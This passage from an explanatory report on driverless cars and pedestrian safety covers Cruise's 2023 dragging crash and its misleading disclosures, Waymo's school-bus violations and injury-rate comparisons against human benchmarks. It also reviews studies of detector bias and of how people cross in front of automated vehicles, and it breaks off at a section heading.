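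Cruise explained on its website that the software had classified the collision as a side impact rather than a frontal one. The car was supposed to pull out of traffic after a minor collision, which makes sense when two cars have scraped each other. According to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities commission, the car could have travelled up to 100 feet to find a place to stop, but it stopped after 20 because it detected something interfering with a wheel.

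This failure resembles the one in Tempe, where Uber's software detected Herzberg but didn't keep track of where she had been. Cruise's software registered a collision but didn't account for where the person had gone. A human driver who had just hit someone would probably not have driven on without looking for them.

The next day, Cruise's engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until the cars could better detect people very close to or beneath them. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided that the fleet's overall record didn't justify grounding it. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case", meaning a very rare combination of events.

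The crash was the first in which a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian, after more than five million miles of driving. This record is weak evidence of safety, because a rate can't be estimated precisely from one event. By the usual statistical methods, it is compatible with a long-run average anywhere from one such injury every 900,000 miles to one every 200 million. The investigation was much more informative about the defect, because any Cruise car running the same software might have done the same thing.

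### What Cruise told the public and its regulators

This time, early reports blamed the robotaxi. San Francisco's fire department announced that rescuers had found a woman pinned beneath an autonomous vehicle, and did not mention the Nissan. The police later judged the Nissan's driver most at fault. Within minutes of the crash, Cruise had video of the Nissan hitting her first, and its executives concentrated on correcting the news coverage.

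By 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise engineer had worked out from the car's data that it had moved with the woman underneath, and he posted this in an internal channel. More than 100 employees knew before the company met any officials that day. Senior executives discussed whether to correct their public statement and decided not to. Well into the afternoon, Cruise's press staff were still telling reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". They also kept showing a video that ended before the dragging. The head of communications wrote to colleagues, "We have no obligation to share anything with the press." CNBC and ABC News both reported the false version.

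Cruise gave regulators more information than it gave reporters, but nobody at the company volunteered that the car had dragged the pedestrian. Before its meeting with Cruise, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had asked by email how the car behaved after the impact. In notes for that meeting, a Cruise lawyer called the car's movement the "biggest issue candidly". Cruise staff planned to play a 45-second video that included the dragging and then wait for questions. An employee played it over a home internet connection that kept failing, and he did not mention the dragging. NHTSA received a copy of the video within hours.

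California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise had shown it video of only part of the crash and that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Quinn Emanuel thought that Cruise had probably played or tried to play the whole video, but a forensic review could not determine which version the department had seen. City transport, police and fire officials saw the full video and discussed the dragging with Cruise.

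The department suspended Cruise's driverless permit on October 24, and the utilities commission suspended its permit too, according to SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise's handling of October accident* (2024). The law firm Quinn Emanuel, working for Cruise and General Motors, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but found no proof that anyone had intentionally misled them. It interviewed no regulators. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, were by then also investigating, according to Smart Cities Dive.

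In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation, which is hard to reconcile with the law firm's more favorable interpretation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, on top of $1.5 million to NHTSA and $112,500 to the utilities commission. These sums were small compared with the billions that General Motors had invested in Cruise. Losing permission to operate in its home city harmed the company far more, and it never rebuilt its business. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024.

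The woman and everyone else who shared the streets with Cruise's cars deserved an honest account of what had happened to her. They got one only because a city politician told a Forbes reporter about the dragging. The reporter asked Cruise about it, and the company chose not to answer. Forbes published the story on October 6, four days after the crash.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. In 2025, Waymo's cars in Atlanta and Austin passed buses showing these signals. NHTSA began investigating in October, after a video showed a Waymo driving around a stopped bus in Atlanta. According to Coglianese (2026), in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a defect could make a car drive on after slowing or stopping for the bus.

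Waymo told NHTSA that it had finished updating the software on November 17, 2025, and it filed a recall in December. Wilson (2026) reported in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* that the recall covered 3,067 cars. But NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified came after the update, and on November 6, 2026, it opened a new inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the agency's incident total is not public and that an inquiry is not a finding.

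*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that schools recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo says it has had no citations over school buses since March 2026. This is encouraging but weaker evidence than it sounds, because a car can pass a bus illegally without being ticketed, and the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

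Waymo's recall filing mentioned no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its robotaxis*. A crash rate would therefore not show the problem, even though the cars were breaking a rule meant to protect children on foot. The case also qualifies one of the main arguments for fleets, that a company can correct a mistake in every car at once. Waymo could send out the update quickly, but outsiders, including school districts that kept their own records, had to show that the problem was continuing.

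### A child outside a school in Santa Monica

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during drop-off. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked car and suffered minor injuries. Waymo said that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It also said that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

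The comparison probably does show an advantage. A car that starts braking sooner will hit people at a lower speed, and a child has a much better chance at 6 mph than at 14. But the comparison treats the starting speed of 17 mph as fixed. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the distance in which the car slowed from 17 to 6 mph would have been enough to stop it completely from about 16 mph. At that speed, it would probably not have touched the child.

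NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough, given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. That is a better test than Waymo's, because careful drivers slow down before they see a child. Whether 17 mph was too fast there depends partly on how much delay passengers should accept to protect children on foot. Himmelreich argues that a company shouldn't make that kind of judgement alone.

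### When the robotaxi was only there

Some crashes involve a robotaxi that did nothing wrong. Early on July 26, 2026, a car hit a woman pushing a cart across Venice Boulevard in Los Angeles, then crossed into the opposite lane and struck a Waymo. The woman was critically injured. ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026) featured the Waymo in its headline, although the other car had hit her. Two people riding in the Waymo also reported injuries, according to The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*, which draws on Waymo's report to NHTSA.

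Police said a car hit a man in Dallas on August 7 and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, and that he died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). The crash began much like the Cruise crash, with a human driver knocking a person towards a robotaxi. What the robotaxi does in the next few seconds can matter a great deal, so investigators have reason to examine its behaviour even when a human driver caused the crash.

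In July 2026, a driver in Miami Beach made a U-turn and hit a cyclist, whose bicycle slid into the front of a stationary Waymo. The cyclist went to hospital with serious injuries. Waymo reported that its car had slowed for a pedestrian and then stopped when the other car pulled out. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* lists this as a Waymo crash with a cyclist because federal rules require operators to report such cases whoever was at fault.

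Simply counting these crash reports would attribute injuries to Waymo that its cars did not cause. Sorting the reports by fault would be fairer, but it would rely on descriptions that the operators write themselves, and the one Cruise gave NHTSA in 2023 was false. Investigators could check that report against the car's video, but for most crashes the public has only the company's description.

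## Crash rates of driverless fleets

Judging how dangerous a driverless fleet is from crash reports requires comparing its crashes per mile with those of human drivers on similar roads. The crash and mileage figures for the fleet and for human drivers come from different sources, and much of the argument over the results is about whether those sources count the same things.

### Counting the fleet's crashes

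In the United States, data on driverless fleets' crashes come from reports required by the Standing General Order, which NHTSA first issued in 2021 to find safety defects. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a company must report a crash if its driving software was in use within 30 seconds of it and the crash killed someone, put someone in hospital, set off an airbag, led to a tow or caused damage above a set threshold. It must also report any crash in which a car strikes a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user.

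Until June 2025, companies had to report any physical contact. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) describe one such report, of a car that had scraped its underside entering a car park. The amended order sets a $1,000 damage threshold for less serious crashes, according to *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary by the law firm Sidley. It also gives companies five days to report a death instead of one, according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025). The damage threshold makes little difference to the count of injured pedestrians, because companies must report hitting a pedestrian whatever the damage.

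NHTSA's crash-reporting order does not require companies to report how many cars they run or how far they drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the federal files alone. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily.

### Building the human benchmark

The human benchmark is the crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads. Researchers usually calculate it from police records and official estimates of traffic. But human drivers often settle minor crashes between themselves, and more than half of all American crashes, including about a third of those that injure someone, are never reported to the police.

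Waymo bases its human crash rate on police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where its cars run. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It then adds the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are missing from police files. This raises the human rate by almost half, because by that estimate the files hold only 68 of every 100 injury crashes. Without the correction, Waymo's reported 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

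Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, left the human crash figures unchanged and filtered the fleet's. They removed duplicates from 1,692 federal reports dated July 2021 to December 2024, which left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, that occurred when the software wasn't driving, or that weren't really crashes.

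The three researchers judged from the company's description of each of the remaining 736 whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They counted every "maybe" as a yes and kept 159. Of those, 64 involved driverless Waymos, which had covered about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same urban areas was 4.06.

Dividing Waymo's crash rate by the human rate gives a ratio of 0.32, or 68% fewer crashes. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.25 to 0.40. Roughly, if the long-run ratio lay outside that range, 64 crashes in that distance would be surprising. If an interval includes 1, there isn't enough data to tell whether the fleet crashes more or less often than human drivers.

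Both comparisons count the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves, so a collision between two human drivers counts as two for the human drivers. Counting it once would make the fleet look nearly twice as bad by comparison, because the average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles.

The main weakness of the IIHS method is that it relies on the crash descriptions. The federal files recorded police involvement in 16% of the crashes that Teoh and colleagues judged too minor to report. If that proportion held for driverless Waymos and all those crashes should have been counted, Waymo would still have had about 44% fewer crashes than human drivers.

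### Results for pedestrians and cyclists

Waymo's latest figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles to the end of June 2026. Over that distance, its cars were in about 182 crashes that injured someone, regardless of fault. Its benchmark for human drivers over the same distance is about 1,023. The table shows the main types of crash.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
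|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Waymo researchers led by Kristofer Kusano published the same kind of breakdown in 2025 for 56.7 million miles, also using 11 crash types. They found that the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections.

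Seven and nine are small counts, but the gaps are too large to be explained by chance. If the benchmark is treated as exact, the usual statistical method gives a reduction of 84% to 97% for pedestrians and 74% to 94% for cyclists. Pedestrian and cyclist crashes make up about 15% of the injury crashes expected from human drivers and 9% of Waymo's injury crashes. The data therefore show no sign of the pattern in the earlier invented example, in which a fleet lowered total injuries but hurt more pedestrians.

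The pedestrian figures also avoid a bias that empty cars introduce into the total. An empty car has fewer people to injure, but a pedestrian it hits can still be hurt. Nearly half the Waymos in the IIHS study's crashes had nobody inside. Of the crashes involving empty Waymos, 81% damaged only property, compared with 55% of those with someone on board.

The IIHS study has too few cases to confirm the result for pedestrians. Waymo's cars had one reportable collision with a pedestrian, while human drivers would have had about four over the same distance, which gives a rate ratio of 0.24 (interval 0.03 to 1.69). They had three with cyclists, while human drivers would have had two or three, which gives a ratio of 1.19 (interval 0.38 to 3.69). Both intervals include 1, so the study provides little evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer collisions with pedestrians than human drivers do, and no evidence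 that they have more with cyclists.

Because there are so few cases, the result also depends heavily on the researchers' judgement. Across all the companies, they decided that 33 of 39 collisions with pedestrians were too minor for a reasonable person to report. Many may have been, since companies must report even a light touch, but reclassifying two or three of them could have greatly changed the pedestrian ratio.

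### San Francisco, Austin and the choice of benchmark

The two sources differ most on San Francisco. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there, its best result in any city. Teoh and colleagues found only 35% fewer crashes of all kinds, but their figures for injury crashes alone, 0.31 per million miles against 1.27, amount to a 76% reduction. Waymo's advantage in the city is therefore smallest in minor crashes, where the comparison depends most on guessing which crashes would have been reported to the police. Streetsblog (2026) also suspected that inconsistent police reporting explained the smaller reduction.

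The human crash rate for San Francisco may also be wrong. Official estimates of driving in the region jumped from 8.2 billion miles in 2023 to 10.5 billion in 2024, which lowered the rate from 2.72 to 2.03 crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues suspect a data error or a change in state reporting, but found that the jump made little difference to their overall results.

The sources disagree more about how dangerous human drivers are. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than five times the IIHS figure. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Most of the remaining difference is probably due to geography, since the IIHS region includes Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo's benchmark gives more weight to the dense districts its cars serve.

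Austin was the only city where the IIHS study found a higher crash rate for Waymo than for human drivers. The difference was 3.6%, which the paper gives as 3% and the IIHS press release, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), gives as 4%. Waymo had only two crashes in 555,000 miles there, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes there than its benchmark.

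The choice of benchmark matters even more for people outside the cars. The next table applies the IIHS study's human crash rates to Waymo's 271.3 million miles. The last column adds injury crashes not reported to police, assuming that almost every police-reported collision with a pedestrian or cyclist involves an injury.

| | Waymo's injury crashes | Expected, Waymo's benchmark | Expected, IIHS human rate | Expected, IIHS rate plus unreported crashes |
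|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 7 | 93 | 23 | 34 |
| Cyclists | 9 | 65 | 14 | 20 |

Compared with the unadjusted IIHS rate, Waymo's cars injure 69% fewer pedestrians per mile, with an interval of 37% to 88%. The reduction for cyclists is 34%, but its interval includes no reduction at all. Adding unreported crashes to the IIHS rate raises the reductions to 79% and 55%, both statistically clear. The IIHS rate is probably too low for this comparison because it includes suburbs where few people walk or cycle. Waymo's cars probably injure far fewer pedestrians per mile than human drivers do, though the reduction could be well short of 93%. The evidence on cyclists points the same way but is weaker.

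### Comparing the mix of crashes

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, works around the missing mileage data by comparing types of crashes rather than crash rates. Jang collected 2,450 crashes that companies had reported up to August 2026 and used a language model to sort them by type from the companies' descriptions. The comparison with human drivers covers only the 828 crashes from 2021 to 2024, because the national sample of police-reported human crashes ends in 2024.

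Under every definition Jang tried, two types of crash made up a smaller share of AV crashes than of human crashes. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was 23% to 46% of the human figure, and the share of single-vehicle crashes was 19% to 56%. In rear-end crashes, the AV hit the vehicle ahead about an eighth as often as it was hit from behind, whereas human-driven vehicles do both equally often.

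Each crash type's share of the total does not show how often a fleet crashes, because a fleet with 90% fewer crashes of every kind would have the same mix. Jang grouped pedestrians with cyclists and animals, and found no difference in that group that held under every definition. This result is compatible with AVs hitting either fewer or more people per mile.

Jang checked the companies' crash descriptions against the recorded points of contact, which showed that the AV had done the hitting in 26 crashes. A language model that read the operators' accounts identified the AV as the striking party in only seven of them, even though Jang had told it to judge by the contact alone. IIHS's researchers worked from the same kind of account. The result shows that companies' wording can shift the apparent blame, though not that they write dishonestly.

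### Why deaths can't settle the comparison

Traffic kills roughly 7,000 pedestrians a year in the United States, over more than 3 trillion miles of driving. That is about 0.22 deaths per 100 million miles. Multiplying by 2.713 gives the number that average American drivers would cause over Waymo's 271.3 million miles:

0.22 × 2.713 ≈ 0.6 pedestrian deaths

The national rate covers freeways and empty country roads, so it is probably too low for city streets. In the cities that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. At that rate, they would be in six over Waymo's distance. If a third of those killed a pedestrian, the expected number of fatal pedestrian crashes would be two.

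A record of no pedestrian deaths over this mileage would prove little about whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. If the cars were exactly as deadly, they would still have a 55% chance of such a record at the national rate, and about a one in seven chance at the higher rate.

Few people have died in crashes involving driverless cars. Teoh and colleagues found no deaths in the federal reports for any company from July 2021 to the end of 2024. NBC Bay Area described a multi-car wreck in San Francisco in early 2025 as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. The Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg had a safety driver. Waymo doesn't publish deaths separately, but its figures imply three crashes with a serious injury or a death, against an expected 58. If that count is complete, at most three crashes involving its cars had killed a pedestrian by June 2026, and there may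 have been none, since the three may have involved other victims or no deaths.

On August 7, after the data ended, a pedestrian in Dallas died when a human driver knocked him into a Waymo. Police said that both vehicles stopped, according to FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*. Waymo's method would include this death because it counts any crash in which a Waymo makes contact, whoever caused it. That one death would change Waymo's record from no pedestrian deaths to a rate close to the human average, although nothing in the police account suggests that the Waymo was at fault.

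Waymo would need to drive about 1.4 billion miles without killing a pedestrian to show with 95% confidence that its cars' pedestrian death rate is below the national rate for human drivers. For the city rate, which is higher, it would need about 400 million miles. If its cars do kill pedestrians, but at half the human rate per mile, showing the difference would take roughly 7 billion miles against the national rate and 2 billion against the city rate. The company drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, so the answer is some years away unless the fleet grows as fast as planned.

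Until then, serious injuries are the nearest substitute. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes that cause them, but doesn't give a separate figure for pedestrians. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, with its software replacing one of the drivers. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Such a test can show how the software handles known dangers, but it is much less likely to reveal a fault like Uber's, which nobody had thought to look for.

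### How far the figures can be trusted

Waymo reports its own mileage, and overstating it would make every crash rate look lower. The total is at least plausible, since 100 million miles in half a year is about 160 miles a day for each of its roughly 3,500 cars, which is reasonable for a taxi. Even if Waymo had reported twice its true mileage, it would still have had 64% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark. Its advantage in pedestrian crashes would disappear only if it had reported 13 times its true mileage.

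Waymo also supplies the crash reports, and Cruise's false report in 2023 shows that a company may leave out the worst part of a crash. Insurance claims are a useful check because injured people file them. The insurer Swiss Re counted claims over 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving and found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers. The study is limited because Waymo took part in it and people with minor injuries may never file a claim.

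A more basic objection is that the average driver is a poor standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, asleep or looking at their phones. Streetsblog complained in its headline about the IIHS study that the human bar is far too low. Teoh and colleagues agree that beating the average driver does not make a fleet safe, but they think the comparison is legitimate because drunk, sleeping and distracted drivers are on the road.

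Nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate directly. If they hit pedestrians half as often as the average driver, Waymo's benchmark would predict about 46 injury crashes instead of 93, and Waymo's seven would still be 85% fewer. The plain IIHS rate would then predict about 11, which is too close to seven to show a difference. Swiss Re's study also makes a stricter comparison, with human drivers of recent models, which have better safety equipment, and found that Waymo's cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims.

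The cars have also driven mostly on slower roads. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened where the limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Both sources exclude freeways, and Waymo's weighting by district removes some of the remaining difference. Neither can match speeds exactly, so the results apply to the kind of city streets Waymo already serves and are not evidence about its freeway driving.

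The benchmarks also cannot be adjusted for time of day, because the estimates of human mileage are annual averages. In the IIHS study, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. If this is because Waymo's cars drive more at night, when crash rates are higher, the comparison is biased against Waymo.

Good results in one city may not carry over to another city or to the next software version. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, examines this problem for insurers, who have to set a price before a fleet has a local record. Using 648 Waymo crashes in four cities, Jang's model gave each city's own record a weight of only 12% to 46% and drew the rest from the pooled record. Miami or Nashville should treat the national figures as a sensible starting estimate and keep its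 own count. Waymo pools all its software versions, but more than a third of its miles date from the first half of 2026, so old versions can't dominate the result for long.

Crash rates also miss much of what bothers people on the street, such as the Waymos that stalled in San Francisco or passed stopped school buses. They leave out cars that frighten someone off a crossing without touching them. The Verge Today (2026) reported that a Waymo held up an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, and noted that such delays rarely appear in the federal data. To measure these problems, cities would need to record blocked crossings and delays themselves, or obtain data on near misses from the companies, whose sensors can already detect them.

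A crash rate per mile doesn't account for how many miles the cars add. Waymo argues that its service would have to increase total driving by more than 80% before it caused more crashes. For trips that replace human driving, the 80% figure understates the company's case, because cars with 18% of the human injury rate could drive more than five times as far before injuries rose. But a robotaxi trip that replaces a walk or a bus ride adds danger from the first mile.

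### Other companies' fleets

All these rates are for Waymo. No other American operator publishes comparable mileage, so IIHS could not calculate rates for the others. IIHS president David Harkey said the present system isn't good enough for continuous monitoring as fleets expand. IIHS wants every operator to report miles by month and place, with driverless and supervised miles reported separately.

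Tesla began its robotaxi service in 2025, after the IIHS data ended. It has to file crash reports, but without a count of its driverless miles, they can't show whether its cars are safer than Waymo's. The Chinese fleets are even harder to judge from outside. NHTSA's reporting order doesn't apply in Guangzhou or Wuhan, so the American data can't show whether Pony.ai's cars have a good record with pedestrians.

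Crash rates have differed between driverless fleets, so one company's safety record should not be assumed to apply to another's. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, Chen and Shladover (2024) found that Cruise's driverless cars had a higher crash rate than Waymo's in San Francisco. Using IIHS data, Teoh and colleagues counted 41 reportable crashes involving driverless Cruise cars, and the company had driven a little over five million miles before its cars came off the road in October 2023. That gives a rough rate of eight crashes per million miles, six times Waymo's rate and more than three times that of human drivers in the San Francisco region. Cruise worked mainly in the dense centre of the city, which accounts for some of the gap with human drivers. Its cars also had two reportable collisions with pedestrians in those five million miles, compared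 with one in 50 million miles for Waymo's.

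## Experiments on detection and crossing

Waymo's 271 million driverless miles included seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, too few to show whether the cars protect some pedestrians less well than others. If one group made up a fifth of the people on foot, and the cars were twice as dangerous to its members as to everyone else, that group would suffer on average 2.3 of the seven crashes instead of 1.4, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Experiments can look for such gaps directly, and can also record what people do in front of the cars when nobody gets hurt.

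### Whom the detectors miss

A pedestrian detector is software that draws a box around each person it finds in a camera image and gives each box a confidence score. Researchers compare these boxes with hand-drawn ones. If none of the detector's boxes overlaps enough with a person's hand-drawn box, the detector has missed that person. The miss rate is the share of people it misses.

The worry about skin tone goes back to Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), who found in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* that detectors were 4 to 10% less precise on darker-skinned pedestrians in American street images. Neither low light nor obstructed views explained the gap. But their main test set had only 100 darker-skinned people, and they calculated that confirming a five-point gap would take 4,000 darker-skinned and 12,000 lighter-skinned people. Brandao's *Age and gender bias in pedestrian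 detection algorithms* (2019) found that detectors performed clearly worse on children.

The claim that pedestrian detectors work less well on darker-skinned people became widely known in 2023. King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023) reported that eight detectors were just over 7.5% more accurate for light-skinned people. *Greater risk of being hit*, in the Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP, repeated the figure. The revised study, Li, Chen and colleagues' *Bias Behind the Wheel* (first version 2023), uses the same number of images and no longer finds the gap. The detectors missed 30.2% of light-skinned pedestrians and 29.7% of dark-skinned ones. With 789 dark-skinned people in the sample and miss rates this high, the study cannot rule out a real gap of three percentage points in either direction, but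 the 7.5% figure should no longer count as a finding.

The gap for children survived the revision. This table gives the average miss rates of the eight detectors.

| Pedestrians | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Men | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Lighter-skinned | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Darker-skinned | 27.2% | 44.0% |

Li and colleagues tested eight detectors on four sets of images, and in 30 of the 32 combinations the detector missed significantly more children than adults. The night figure for children is less certain because the percentages imply a sample of only 71. The most likely reason for the gap is that a child takes up fewer pixels than an adult at the same distance. A car would therefore often detect a child later, when the child is closer, and driving more slowly would help make up for the delay.

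Detection also depends on posture. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians photographed in 31 European cities. The detectors missed people seen from the side an average of 6.3 percentage points more often than people seen from behind, and people standing with their legs together 6.8 points more often than people in mid-stride. People are usually side-on to approaching cars when they cross the road, and usually have their legs together when they wait at the kerb.

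The miss rate rose by about 21 points when something hid a person's ankle, knee or hip, compared with 12 for the arms and shoulders and 5 for the head. A parked car hides the legs of a person standing behind it, and the child whom a Waymo hit in Santa Monica had run out from behind a parked car.

Engineers also have to decide how confident a detector must be before the car acts on its output. In tests by Khoshkdahan and colleagues, one general-purpose detector missed 6% of pedestrians when they accepted every detection and 62% when they required a confidence of 0.75. A low threshold finds more people but also produces more false alarms, the problem that led Uber's engineers to add their one-second pause. A reported miss rate therefore needs to include the threshold.

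According to *PMMA* (Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau, 2026), the standard collections of driving images, including Waymo's public one, don't separate people who use mobility aids, such as wheelchairs, from other pedestrians. Nobody can use those labels to calculate how often detectors miss these people. The three researchers made their own collection of more than 28,000 images showing wheelchairs, walkers and canes, but they filmed it from a four-metre pole in a Montreal car park, with graduate students acting as the people using them. The images can help engineers train detectors, but they can't show how often a car at street level misses a real wheelchair user at dusk.

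### Whether cars in service have the same gaps

Jie Zhang, who worked on the study that King's College London publicised, said that manufacturers don't release details of their detection software. She argued that they usually build on the same open-source systems, so researchers could be quite sure that the cars had the same biases. Her argument has some support, since one of the eight detectors belongs to a family that Baidu's driving platform, Apollo, has used.

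Waymo's cars injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, which makes it unlikely that they fail to notice a quarter of adults and nearly half of children. The test detectors judge one photograph at a time, whereas a car in service checks the same person many times a second. If each check were independent, a detector that misses 44% of children would miss the same child five times in a row less than 2% of the time. The checks aren't independent, though, because a child half hidden by a van in one image is usually still half hidden in the next.

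Most robotaxis also carry lidar and radar, which don't depend on street lighting as cameras do. It is less clear how much these sensors help with detecting pedestrians. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025), a review of detection methods, compares the best systems on KITTI, a public set of test scenes used in research. Combining camera and lidar clearly improved the detection of cars but made only a marginal difference for pedestrians, who are small and return few laser points. These results may not apply to robotaxis, whose operators have far more data and better sensors.

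Even a very good detector can miss children more often than adults. The most accurate detectors that Li and colleagues tested missed about 5% of adults and 26% of children, and the worst missed 45% and 61%. The most accurate detectors found more adults and more children, but the gap between the two groups was wider, at about 21 percentage points instead of 16. Parents can therefore infer from Waymo's low crash rate that the cars are probably good at finding children, but not whether the remaining risk falls mostly on children. Testing the actual cars on a closed track, with dummies of different sizes and some in wheelchairs, would answer that question much better than testing software on more photographs.

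After detecting a pedestrian, a driverless car must decide whether to stop, and some developers now use general-purpose language models to help with that decision. For *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,157 descriptions of street scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross. They changed only a detail about the pedestrian and asked each model whether the car should stop. Qwen-3, a small model, answered that it should 92% of the time when the description didn't mention the pedestrian's gender, 61% when it described a woman, and 10% when it described someone as paralysed. GPT-4o, a much larger model, did so almost every time, with differences of about half a percentage point.

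The result for paralysis may partly reflect a confused inference that a paralysed person can't step into the road. That inference wouldn't justify the result, since the scene already had her starting to cross. The study didn't test any car in service, and its models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. But its method would transfer easily to newer models, and it exposes a kind of unfairness that a detection test would miss. American drivers already make Black pedestrians wait about 30% longer at crosswalks, according to research that Yoldas and colleagues cite, and software trained on human driving could learn to do the same.

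Software could also treat people differently for their benefit. In tests for *VLM-VPI* (2026), a planner that kept a 40% wider margin around children had 4 near-collisions with them instead of 10. For older people, a 20% wider margin cut near-collisions from 11 to 5, and a 40% wider margin cut them to 4. Adjusting the margin by age depends on the software guessing ages correctly. Giving everyone the 40% wider margin might protect both groups without any guessing, but it would make journeys slower.

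### People crossing in front of automated vehicles

The best-documented observation of crossings comes from Greenwich in London, where four automated shuttle pods ran through a space previously used only by pedestrians and cyclists. *Pedestrians' perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing interactions* (Hulse, 2022) describes what researchers saw there over five weeks in the winter of 2018. The pods had the word "driverless" on their sides and travelled at about 9 mph. Each carried a steward who could take over, but reflective windows hid everyone inside.

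Of the 66 people who reached an unmarked crossing point as a pod approached, 48% crossed in front of it, 41% stepped out and passed behind it, and 11% waited. In earlier studies of ordinary traffic, 60 to 65% of people didn't wait at such places, compared with 89% here. Most of those who stepped out did so with the pod no more than ten metres away. Nobody waved or spoke to it. But the pods were slow and few, and the earlier studies took place on other streets with faster vehicles. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of having no driver from that of a speed slow enough for most people to step clear.

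On the open stretch of the route, 54% of passers-by walked in the middle or spread across the width before the pods arrived. When a pod came towards them, 95% moved aside, and 73% did so when it came from behind, mostly towards the open riverside. One man deliberately made a pod crawl behind him, then swore at it and let it by. Hulse interprets moving aside as a sign of discomfort and warns that it would become a nuisance if people met many pods on one walk. The sample can't show how disabled people fared, as only one of the 530 people observed, with or without the pods, used a mobility aid.

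Other experiments suggest that people respond mainly to the vehicle's movement. For *Ghost Driver* (2016), Rothenbücher and colleagues at Stanford hid a driver inside a car-seat costume and watched 67 people encounter what looked like an empty car. People managed smoothly unless the car moved into the crosswalk just as they were about to cross. Hulse also reviews a Dutch virtual-reality experiment in which the vehicle's speed and the size of the gap predicted whether people crossed, while the presence of a driver did not. Virtual reality lets researchers vary one factor at a time, which they cannot do on a street, but participants who misjudge a crossing face no risk of injury.

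### Lights and text on the car

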